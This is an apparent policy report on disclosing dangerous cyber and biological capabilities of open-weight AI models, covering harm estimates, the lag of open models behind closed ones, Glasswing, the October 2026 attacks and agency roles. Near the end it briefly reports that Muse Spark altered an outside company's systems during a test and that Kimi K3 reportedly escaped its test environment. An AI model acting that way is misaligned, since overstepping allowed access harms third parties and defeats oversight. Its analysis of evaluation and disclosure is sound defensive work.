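The rule compares two moments, but harm builds up in between. Attackers can use a public warning on the day it appears, while defenders need time to respond. Suppose that in the cyber example the protected share rises steadily from 20% to 60% over 30 days, and that nothing would have changed without a warning. The product starts at 1.5 and falls below 1 after day 20. Over the whole month, the warning causes about 12% more harm than no warning would have. Later reductions in harm offset this increase by about day 45, and from then on total harm is lower than it would have been without the warning.

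Private notice could remove much of the early harm. If defenders made the same progress during 20 days of secrecy, the product would not rise above 1 when the finder published. This scenario is optimistic, because most network operators wouldn't be on the private list, and attackers might find the capability themselves in the meantime.

A before-and-after comparison can make a warning seem responsible for changes that would have happened anyway, so it is better to compare the same date with and without the warning. If 55% of attackers would have known by the end of the month anyway, the warning raised that share by only 5 points, to 60%. If 30% of targets would have been protected without the warning, the product becomes 1.09 × 0.57, or about 0.62, and the case for publishing is stronger. But if most operators were already installing patches and 55% of targets would have been protected, the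 product is about 0.97, and the warning achieves very little.

The rule also assumes that attackers hit protected and unprotected targets at random. This is reasonable for a malicious web page that anyone might visit, because halving the number of outdated browsers roughly halves the number of victims. It is less reasonable for a gang that wants to extort ten hospitals this year, because the gang can look for hospitals that haven't installed updates and may still find ten after most have. Epoch's researchers were especially worried about phones and the software in home routers, which often wait weeks or months for updates. If the warning mainly protects people who would have updated quickly anyway, the second ratio should be closer to 1.

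The finder should also weight attackers by how much harm they could do with the information, because a hundred curious teenagers who learn about a biological capability may add less danger than one well-equipped laboratory. This weighting makes an already uncertain number harder to estimate. In biology, it usually counts against publishing, because the few groups with the equipment and money to act are also the most likely to study a technical warning closely.

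A finder who waits can still publish next week, but can't take the information back after publishing. For a catastrophic capability, the finder should therefore want a product well below 1 before making a public announcement, especially when the estimate rests on guesses. Waiting also does harm in cyber, where attackers may already be using the model while defenders remain uninformed.

### Applying it to what the warning contains

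A warning can state that a capability exists, how strong it is, and how to elicit it. Each of these details helps attackers and defenders by different amounts, so the finder should apply the rule each time they add one. The table divides the two public warnings above into steps, again with illustrative numbers. The last row adds the elicitation method, which neither warning included.

| Content added | Cyber: attackers who know | Cyber: protected targets | Cyber: product for this step | Biology: attackers who know | Biology: protected targets | Biology: product for this step |
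|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | 40% to 55% | 20% to 40% | 1.03 | 5% to 15% | 10% to 15% | 2.83 |
| How strong it is | 55% to 60% | 40% to 60% | 0.73 | 15% to 20% | 15% to 30% | 1.10 |
| How to elicit it | 60% to 75% | 60% to 62% | 1.19 | 20% to 30% | 30% to 31% | 1.48 |

In the cyber example, a bare announcement that the model is good at hacking does slightly more harm than good, because it gives defenders too little to act on. Also saying how strong the capability is helps defenders much more than attackers, and the two disclosures together give the 0.75 from the first example. A finder who is ready to name the model should usually state the capability's strength in the same notice.

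Publishing the elicitation method then makes things worse, with a product of 1.19. A finder who tested only the complete warning would miss this, because they would get 0.89 and conclude that it was safe to publish everything.

Details can still persuade sceptical defenders. Mozilla Hacks' *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update slowly. In May it released a small sample of recent reports early, hoping to convince other software projects that AI had become good at finding serious flaws. Those flaws already had patches, so the risk was limited. For a capability in released weights, it is safer to give the method to a second laboratory and publish that laboratory's confirmation.

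In the biology example, none of the three levels passes the test for public release. The finder can tell DNA suppliers and health agencies that the capability exists and how strong it is, and give the method to one laboratory that can check the claim. If a newspaper then reports that the capability exists, the finder can no longer keep the informed share of attackers from rising, and only has to decide whether to publish the capability's strength. On these numbers, publishing it would be worthwhile only if it raised the protected share from 15% to more than about 36%, so the finder would need to know what the public could do with the information.

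## Can defenders act in the time a warning gives?

A warning protects more targets the faster defenders can act and the later attackers start. Lead time is the interval between defenders learning of a capability and attackers using it widely. Nobody has measured it directly for an open-weight model. In cybersecurity, a rough substitute is the time between a closed model showing an ability and an open model matching it. During that time, defenders can see what is coming, and some can use the closed model to prepare.

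### How far open models trail closed ones

UK AISI's July 2026 estimate was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It is based on two test methods that gave different results.

One method uses 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw or breaking weak cryptography. The easiest suit someone with a technical job and little security knowledge, and the eight hardest require at least ten years of experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

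The other method tests whether a model can complete a whole attack on a simulated company network. One such network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that UK AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. A full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. The strongest closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly finished the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

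UK AISI trusts the network result less because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no defenders trying to stop the attack, and when a model stalls, testers can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

They also cautioned that their result didn't predict whether open models would match the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on complete ExploitBench attacks in under five months, so the estimate held despite the jump, at least on that test.

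A warning about a capability in open weights comes after the four-month gap between closed and open models has ended, because no one can find the capability until the weights are released. A network operator who started preparing when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April had until the end of August. One who waited for CAISI's September report on GLM-5.3 started about three weeks after attackers could download the model. The best time to tell defenders to prepare is therefore when a closed model first shows the capability, with a note that an open model will probably follow within about half a year.

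### What early access did for Glasswing's partners

Project Glasswing tested how much defenders can do with such a head start. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026, giving Mythos Preview to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation for defensive work on their own products and on open-source software. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations joined in June. Companies under Chinese or Russian control could not join because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

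Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used that exclusion to estimate the effect of access. The data cover about 177,000 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026, including 720 that appear only in China's national database. Mosk matched each flaw to the company whose product it affected, and mainly compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms over the six months before and after the launch. The comparison uses the proportional change in each group's monthly disclosures, so the estimate doesn't count it as an effect when a large company simply publishes more flaws than a small one.

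Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. The two groups' disclosure rates had not been diverging before access began, and Mosk found no effect when testing a false launch date one year earlier.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The Chinese firms are smaller, and two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for a large share of their flaws. Chinese law also restricts what companies may tell foreigners about flaws. When Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms instead, the increase was only about 40% and the evidence for it was weaker. That comparison stops in May, before any of the 26 could have joined, so it covers only two months of access.

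Mythos Preview probably wasn't the only cause of the rise. Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month, which is good evidence that the model helped. But that increase accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024. Independent researchers did not have the model, but better public tools or the publicity around Glasswing may have drawn them in.

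Attackers don't seem to have profited from the extra disclosures. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month, initially 1.4%, fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws stayed about the same, so the share fell mainly because the firms published many flaws that nobody was attacking. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks, but exploitation is too rare to rule out a moderate rise or fall. Few attackers had a comparable model for most of that period, so the result is a poor guide to what happens after an open-weight release.

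### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

On 22 May Anthropic said that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month, most of them not yet public. Mosk's estimate amounts to about 470 extra published flaws a month across all 13 firms. At that pace, publishing 10,000 would take 21 months. The two counts are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's partners also searched open-source software and the company reported its own figure. Even so, the gap suggests the partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. Open-source maintainers also have to handle reports from elsewhere, including the flaws that Z.ai's models found in the Linux kernel.

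Mosk looked for a slowdown in repairs and didn't find one. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reported each flaw and when the vendor shipped a fix. Glasswing firms fixed these flaws at least about as quickly as before, though they still typically took more than three months. Linux distributions, which package software for users, passed on most fixes within a day of publication. These records include only flaws that somebody has fixed and disclosed, so they omit reports still waiting in a queue, where a shortage of maintainers would show up.

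After a vendor ships a fix, its customers still have to install it. Landolt and colleagues cite an average of about 63 days for software-sector organisations to deal with a known flaw. Attackers can be much faster. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream, whose team saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public. Experts told Axios that AI should eventually help defenders find and patch flaws automatically, but that over the next two to three years attackers would automate their work before defenders saw the benefits.

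### The Oracle's Gambit: a head start needs unequal access

*The Oracle's Gambit*, by Landolt and colleagues, shows why the longer repair process matters so much by modeling a race between a defender and an attacker over the same flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the defender's patch. Each step has some chance of succeeding each week, and a better AI model raises that chance.

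An AI developer moves first in the model by choosing when each side gets its new system. It can release the system to everyone at once, give it to defenders for some number of weeks before the public, or keep it from both sides. Landolt and colleagues estimated the weekly chances by showing test results to a panel of five AI-simulated security experts. From those chances, the average time each side needs for a single flaw is easy to calculate, leaving out attacks that start from a patch:

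| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | About 10 weeks | About 7 weeks |
| Only the defender; the attacker has Opus 4.6 | About 10 weeks | About 12 weeks |

Giving both sides the better AI model speeds them both up but leaves the attacker ahead. In the full model, attacks become more frequent as the shared system improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, and defenders are hardly better off. A period of exclusive access lets the defender finish first. Landolt and colleagues found that offering such a period was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of their simulations. When the simulation included Mythos Preview and two flaws, the best length was 24 weeks.

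That figure is close to the gap of nearly five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but the match means little because the best length depends on how much delay costs the developer, which Landolt and colleagues had to assume. The weekly chances also come from simulated experts, though the general result held when the researchers varied them. The more robust finding is that testing and writing patches affect the outcome more than finding flaws does. Extra maintainers could therefore help defenders more than a better bug-finding model would.

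Landolt and colleagues don't discuss open-weight models, but it follows from their work that defenders get no period of exclusive access when weights are published, because everyone gets the model at once. Nobody can create that period later by taking the model away from attackers, and a warning doesn't change who has the model.

A private warning can still give defenders a smaller advantage if attackers have the weights but haven't realised what the AI can do. That advantage would last only until attackers tried the right task. The theoretical model assumes that both sides always see each other's progress, so it can't be used to estimate how much this advantage would help. Defenders could gain a longer advantage if they got access to a stronger closed model along with the warning, since an attacker limited to GLM-5.3 would again be a generation behind. A company that wanted to help after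 an open-weight release could offer that access to maintainers who had missed out on Glasswing.

### October 2026

The flaws that became public between 16 and 23 October showed how little time defenders can have. The most serious were two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Security researchers called them PHP2Shell. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that news of them leaked before the fixes were ready. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the PHP project released its fixes. Several European governments took websites offline on 21 October, the day of the release.

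Many users could not get a fix immediately. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026), a guide for software teams, shows that Red Hat still had no fix for one of its PHP packages the next day, and that PHP versions 8.1 and older got no official release. Anyone running a ready-made WordPress package also had to wait for its maintainers to update it.

On 21 October, GitLab, a service where programmers store and manage code, patched a maximum-severity flaw that its 12 October updates did not protect against, according to eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026). The volunteers behind Alpine Linux had upgraded GitLab, then discovered after an attempted break-in that the underlying flaw was still open in Ruby, a separate component on the same server. They rebuilt the server, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s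 GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026). People who follow an advisory that only recommends installing the latest update could likewise remain vulnerable.

Some defenders had plenty of time to install fixes but did not. Plex, which makes software for home media servers, had released fixes in early August for four flaws that attackers were exploiting in October, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*.

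Companies that investigate break-ins were soon overwhelmed. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms, and most reported 30% to 100% more incidents in October than in the period each used for comparison. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, which carried the survey, reports that the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026) reports that one American victim agreed to pay a ransom, but its attackers told it to wait because they were too busy.

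The survey also contains evidence against a general surge. Rapid7 handled 41% more incidents than a year earlier but no more critical ones, and Sophos and Huntress saw little change in their case counts. iDNES.cz's *Hackeři s pomocí AI jednodušeji útočí na firmy. Experti jim nestíhají pomáhat* reports that Sophos still billed 23% more hours, so each case may have taken more work. The firms sell incident response, which gives them a reason to describe demand as overwhelming. Their figures are decent evidence that many responders had no spare capacity, but weaker evidence of how much hacking increased worldwide.

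It is harder to show that AI caused the wave. Researchers on the defenders' side used AI to find the PHP flaws. Dream found signs of AI-assisted tools in an attack campaign that took over 24 firewalls through PHP2Shell, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Experts in the Reuters survey blamed freely available software that lets AI models work almost unaided. That software can often run closed models as well as open ones, so its popularity doesn't show which kind the attackers used.

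The limited evidence weighs against open models having been used in this case. An exploit for PHP2Shell needs adjusting for each target. Hacktron, a security company, found that the best closed models could do this in hours, while the open models it tested failed. This was one company's test of one flaw, and Hacktron expects the gap to narrow. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 can build a serious attack, but nobody has publicly tied October's break-ins to it or to any other open model.

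A shortage of responders limits what a warning can achieve, whatever caused the shortage. Security staff will do less about a notice if they are already working nights when it arrives. Before setting the publication date, the finder could ask a few large recipients how much work they can take on, unless attackers are already using the capability.

### Biology: from days to years

UK AISI's gap applies only to cyber, and its testers say it shouldn't be used to infer anything about other abilities. OpenAI's gpt-oss study gives a rough comparison for biology. After further training, the open model did about as well on SecureBio's tests as o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months before it. Because OpenAI made both models, other developers' open models may trail by longer.

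The useful responses in biology take very different amounts of time. DNA suppliers can change their screening software quickly, and in the Paraphrase Project a first fix took a week or two. Health agencies can ask laboratories to look for an unusual pathogen within days if those laboratories already collect and test samples, but setting up a new network takes far longer. Vaccines take longer still. Regulators authorised the first widely used Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after Chinese researchers published the virus's sequence, which was exceptionally fast.

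The table puts these times beside those for cyber. The times for laboratories and for replacing old equipment are rough estimates.

| Defender | Action | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | Fix a flaw that an outsider reports privately | About 110 days before Glasswing, from Mosk's data on Glasswing firms |
| Linux distribution | Pass a published fix to users | Often one day |
| US government agency | Install a fix for a flaw that attackers are using | Three days allowed for a GitLab flaw in September, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw* |
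| Company | Deal with a known flaw across its systems | About 63 days on average |
| Power or water utility | Replace equipment that it can't update | Years |
| DNA supplier | Update screening software | One to two weeks for a first fix, months to test it widely |
| Public-health laboratory | Look for a named threat in samples it already collects | Days to weeks |
| Vaccine maker | Develop and test a new vaccine | About 11 months at best so far, usually years |

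A warning issued after an open-weight release can still prompt quick actions, such as installing existing software fixes or updating DNA screening. It comes too late to start developing a vaccine if an attacker needs only months. Health agencies would have to fund vaccines against likely threats before anyone finds the capability, and could then use a warning to decide which of those vaccines to speed up.

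## Can AI safety institutes and CISA handle a warning?

Software makers and health agencies can respond sooner if an official body confirms a finding and tells the right people. AI safety institutes know how to test a model, but few hospital security teams read their reports. Cyber agencies send hospitals alerts routinely, but their staff mostly study software flaws and intruders. Five bodies in the United States and Europe could each do part of the job:

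| Body | Legal powers | Technical skill | Route for reports | Reach to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | None over developers | Strong on testing models for cyber ability | Direct contact; a main federal contact for companies on AI testing | Mostly its published assessments |
| UK AISI | None over developers | Strong on testing models, including on simulated networks | Direct contact | Mostly its published assessments |
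| CISA (US) | Can give orders to civilian federal agencies | Strong on software flaws and break-ins | Established channels for flaws and incidents | Very wide |
| National Cyber Security Centre, NCSC (UK) | Advises; does not regulate | Strong on software flaws and break-ins | Established channels for flaws and incidents | Wide within the UK |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents, test models and require changes, backed by fines | Can bring in independent experts | Incident reports from developers; alerts from a scientific panel | Little direct contact with network operators |

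CAISI cannot order a developer to do anything. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give NIST, CAISI's parent agency, access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for members of Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements left out some leading companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI can test an open-weight model without such an agreement.

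UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also relies on companies' consent for early access. It published its first analysis of how far open models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities in July 2026, but it had already internally tested open models released between January and September 2025. The British government could therefore see the gap narrowing before most network operators could.

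The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers. The AI Act lets it ask a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, which would stop official downloads but not affect existing copies. The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a formal alert, similar to a capability warning, if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. A university that found a dangerous capability has no right to send a formal alert, but it could take its evidence to a panel member. The AI Office would then need national cyber teams to reach hospitals and power companies.

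The NCSC can reach British organisations directly, through its advisories and a free service that alerts them to signs of trouble on their own networks. But it is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, so it faces the same suspicion as the NSA that it might keep a useful finding to itself.

### Kimi K3: a result before the weights

In July 2026 the British and American institutes published a test of an open-weight model before anyone could download it. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

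They used two tests that they had also run on GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the top level, at which an attacker can run any code, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, three points more than in the report CAISI had published six days earlier, so small differences between scores on this test mean little.

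The other test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models already on public release had also completed it, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

One success in ten tries is a rough measurement, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. A low rate could be enough for an attacker with many targets, although failed attempts on a real network can set off alarms, and the simulation had no penalty for that. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it a way in and told it to.

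The institutes tested the closed US models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. Members of the public can't switch those safeguards off, so an ordinary criminal choosing between Kimi K3 and a public version of a closed model would face a smaller gap than the one in the test scores. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rested on ExploitBench alone, because the way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run.

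The Decoder suggests one reason why Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on cyber ones. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about building attacks. This is speculation based on an accusation, but if it is right, safeguards on closed models also limit what models trained on their answers learn. That limit would be temporary at best, since three weeks later Z.ai announced much higher scores for GLM-5.3, which it had trained on cyber tasks directly.

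Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as it had promised. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Few individuals could run it themselves, though they could rent it from a hosting company. The assessment gave Moonshot little reason to delay, since it showed that the model was well behind the best closed ones.

The assessment reached defenders four days before the weights were released, but it contained no advice for them. Because the result was so mild, the lack of advice probably did little harm. If Kimi K3 had matched the leading US models, four days would have been enough for CISA and the NCSC to write an alert and for large companies to install available updates ahead of schedule. Most software makers could not have fixed new flaws in that time.

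### How fast the institutes are

The official assessment of Kimi K3 was by far the fastest of four whose dates are public. CAISI published the oldest, its evaluation of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, in December 2025.

| Model | Announced | Weights public | Official result | Days from announcement | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Same day | 12 December | 36 | 36 days after |
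| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Same day | Completed 8 July, published 17 July | 22 to completion, 31 to publication | 31 days after |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July | 23 July | 7 | 4 days before |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Around 28 August | 17 September | 34 | About 20 days after |

The institutes assessed Kimi K3 quickly partly because they did less. Their assessment reported two cyber tests, while CAISI's 21-page report on GLM-5.2 also covers general ability, biology questions and attempts to hijack the model. An institute could publish a short cyber result in the first week and a full report a month later.

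GLM-5.3 shows why the short test matters. Z.ai gave two weeks' notice, but official confirmation still came about 20 days after the weights were released. If CAISI had published results from two tests within seven days of the release, defenders would have had them almost two weeks sooner. The short test would still need to be checked against a known score.

CAISI also finished its GLM-5.2 assessment nine days before publishing it, long enough to privately brief CISA, the NCSC and the largest software makers. An institute could routinely give such briefings before publication, so that defenders don't lose the time it spends editing a report.

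Some of what CAISI measures would be useful in a warning. Its Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation reported that in the first month the model had only 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. Low uptake suggests that fewer criminals have tried a model, although a capable group needs only one copy. The same evaluation also scored how often the model repeated Chinese government talking points, which may make a cyber warning from CAISI less convincing to readers outside the United States.

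### CISA's tools

CISA has several ways to reach people who have never heard of CAISI. It publishes advisories, often jointly with the FBI, the NSA and foreign agencies. It can subpoena internet providers to find out who owns exposed equipment, then call the owner. It also works with industry information-sharing centres.

CISA's most influential tool is probably its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Civilian federal agencies have to act on each listed flaw by a set date. Private companies don't, but many use the list to decide what to repair first. A flaw goes on the list if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers are using it, and there is a clear way to fix or limit it. A model's ability to build attacks can't meet those conditions.

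CISA could still use a capability finding to set repair deadlines. If testers show that an open-weight model can cheaply exploit a certain kind of browser flaw, CISA could give agencies less time to repair such flaws when it adds them to the list. For flaws that attackers haven't yet used, it could publish an advisory naming the ones the model exploited in tests. That would introduce people who already follow CISA's advice to the Japanese institute's idea of ranking flaws partly by what a model has done with them.

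After attackers began exploiting the widely used Log4j logging tool in 2021, CISA, companies and others spent months finding and repairing affected products, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Many companies did not know that their products contained Log4j. If an open-weight model found flaws in many such components at once, CISA and companies could have to run several of these searches at the same time.

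CISA would have fewer people to handle a warning, having lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025. That year the administration also asked Congress to cut the agency's budget of about $3 billion by nearly $500 million. CISA stopped funding the centre that shares cyber warnings with state and local governments, so the centre had to rely more on membership fees. Small towns and public hospitals are among the defenders least likely to hear about a dangerous model from another source.

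Companies also need legal protection before they share what they know. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits when they share details of cyber threats with the government or each other. Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025, then revived it with a short extension. The law describes threats in terms such as malicious code and security flaws, so a company's lawyers might doubt whether it covers a finding that someone else's model is good at hacking.

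Cyber agencies have issued general warnings about AI. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. On 15 July, CISA, the NSA, the NCSC and the Dutch and Japanese cyber response bodies issued joint guidance, which the legal blog Inside Privacy links to a wider push for coordinated disclosure and safer software. These statements show that the agencies can agree on a text and publish it in several countries at once, but a network operator who read them would not know which model to worry about or what to update first.

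Officials could easily write the wrong kind of notice about a named model. The NSA and the White House cyber director's office considered an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That might protect a company from hidden weaknesses in a model it was about to install, but it would not protect a hospital that has never used Kimi K3 from an attacker who uses it.

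### Executive Order 14409

The main US attempt to connect AI testing with cyber defence is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Beyond the clearinghouse for software flaws, the order directs CISA to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

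The order also directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, in consultation with NIST and other agencies. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting CISA and others. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". Developers and officials choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

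Classification makes these tests less useful for warnings. The order lets agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it doesn't mention software maintainers or hospitals. Someone would have to write an unclassified version before most defenders could see the results. CAISI's ordinary tests start out unclassified, so their results could go into a warning the same day.

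The order also includes little about funding. It has to rely on existing funds, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), based on unnamed people briefed at White House meetings, reported that several officials from different parts of the administration, rather than one office, would review each model. It was unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that companies at one meeting could not scan or photograph the final text, so they were working largely from memory. The final text also had no process for publicly reporting incidents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling",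 Fortune (2026) reported.

The clearinghouse has moved faster. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle, under the Treasury, and said that it was already receiving and ranking software flaws. Officials told CyberScoop that they had worked on its reporting platform with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which also houses CERT/CC. Outsiders can use the platform to report flaws that AI has found. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a client note from the law firm K&L Gates, reports that at the end of July the administration had still not explained how companies could take part or how it would protect what they submitted.

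Gold Eagle only takes reports of flaws, but it could still be useful for capability warnings. If its staff recorded which model found each flaw, a cluster of serious reports credited to one open-weight model would be an early sign of what attackers could do with it. This would require one extra field on the reporting form and somewhere for staff to report such patterns.

### Who passes a finding from the testers to CISA?

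Government testers and cyber agencies have had formal contact. In 2024 CAISI's predecessor set up a task force on national security testing whose members included the NSA and Homeland Security, with CISA taking part. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that Homeland Security lead a new centre for sharing information on AI threats, with CAISI's help. The British government said in 2025 that UK AISI would draw on the NCSC's expertise.

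A task force lets officials get to know each other, but responding to a warning also requires a rule about who acts and when. The executive order doesn't provide one. It directs agencies to consult NIST on classified tests but doesn't address what CAISI should do when it finds something alarming in its own unclassified tests of a model that is already public. The announcement of Gold Eagle doesn't mention CAISI.

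The June 2026 dispute over Amazon's report about Fable shows what happens without such a rule. The government forced Anthropic to take down two models on 12 June, and Anthropic restored access on 30 June after the two sides reached an agreement. Hersman calls this a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules without an agreed set of facts. Because the models were closed, the government could keep them offline during the dispute. If they had been open-weight, attackers could have kept using them for those 18 days.

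A short agreement between CAISI and CISA could fix much of this. CAISI would tell CISA within a day when a first test showed that an open-weight model had passed an agreed score, and would label the result as unconfirmed. CISA would then have a fixed time, perhaps three days, to warn the largest software makers or explain in writing why it hadn't. UK AISI and the NCSC could adopt the same rule. The agreement would need no new law. It would have given CISA several weeks' notice of GLM-5.2, because the testers would not have had to finish their full report first.

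### Should the review cover open-weight models?

The unpublished framework covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios. The executive order is broader, telling agencies to assess the cyber capabilities of "AI models" without excluding open ones. The reported exclusion doesn't stop the NSA or CAISI from downloading and testing an open-weight model, but developers of open models lose the route to an early review.

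Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the exclusion is a mistake. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a developer should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not it later publishes the weights. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a badly configured security test. Meta planned to publish the next version's weights, and MacCarthy saw no sense in testing that version less thoroughly. He also cites cybersecurity researchers who said that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

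A safety review of an open model can measure what the model is able to do without its safeguards, and defenders can use that result after release to decide what to prepare for. This answers opponents who call such a review pointless because people can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy instead replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by further training or by training another model on their outputs. This is his weakest argument, because a company that hosts a closed model can watch for such training and stop it.

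MacCarthy goes further and would ban open-weight models that fail. Critics such as the journalist Tony Peng say weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only honest users. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and that US law can reach both. His answer probably holds for very large models such as Kimi K3, but much less so for smaller ones that a group could run on its own machines.

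The strongest objection to including open models is that many of the best ones are Chinese, and the framework depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", the models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers have a different fear, that customers will come to prefer closed models with a government seal of approval.

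A voluntary review would still be worth offering to American developers of open-weight models. A bad result before release can lead to a delay, and the 30 days would give software makers a head start while the weights are still private. For Chinese models, the institutes will have to rely on tests in the days between launch and the release of the weights, as happened with Kimi K3. They could ask developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai for access during that period without asking them to accept American rules. Developers that publish the weights on launch day, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, leave no time for such tests.

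### Who would receive a biological warning?

Someone who finds a dangerous biological capability has a harder time knowing whom to call than someone who finds a cyber one. Hersman wrote in July 2026 that government and industry had no established way to share information about biological risks from AI. Cyber agencies deal with attacks every day and have built channels for discussing them, but biological attacks are too rare to have given anyone the same practice. The executive order doesn't help, because its tests and clearinghouse concern cyber. Being able to coach someone through making a virus would not make an open-weight model a "covered frontier model."

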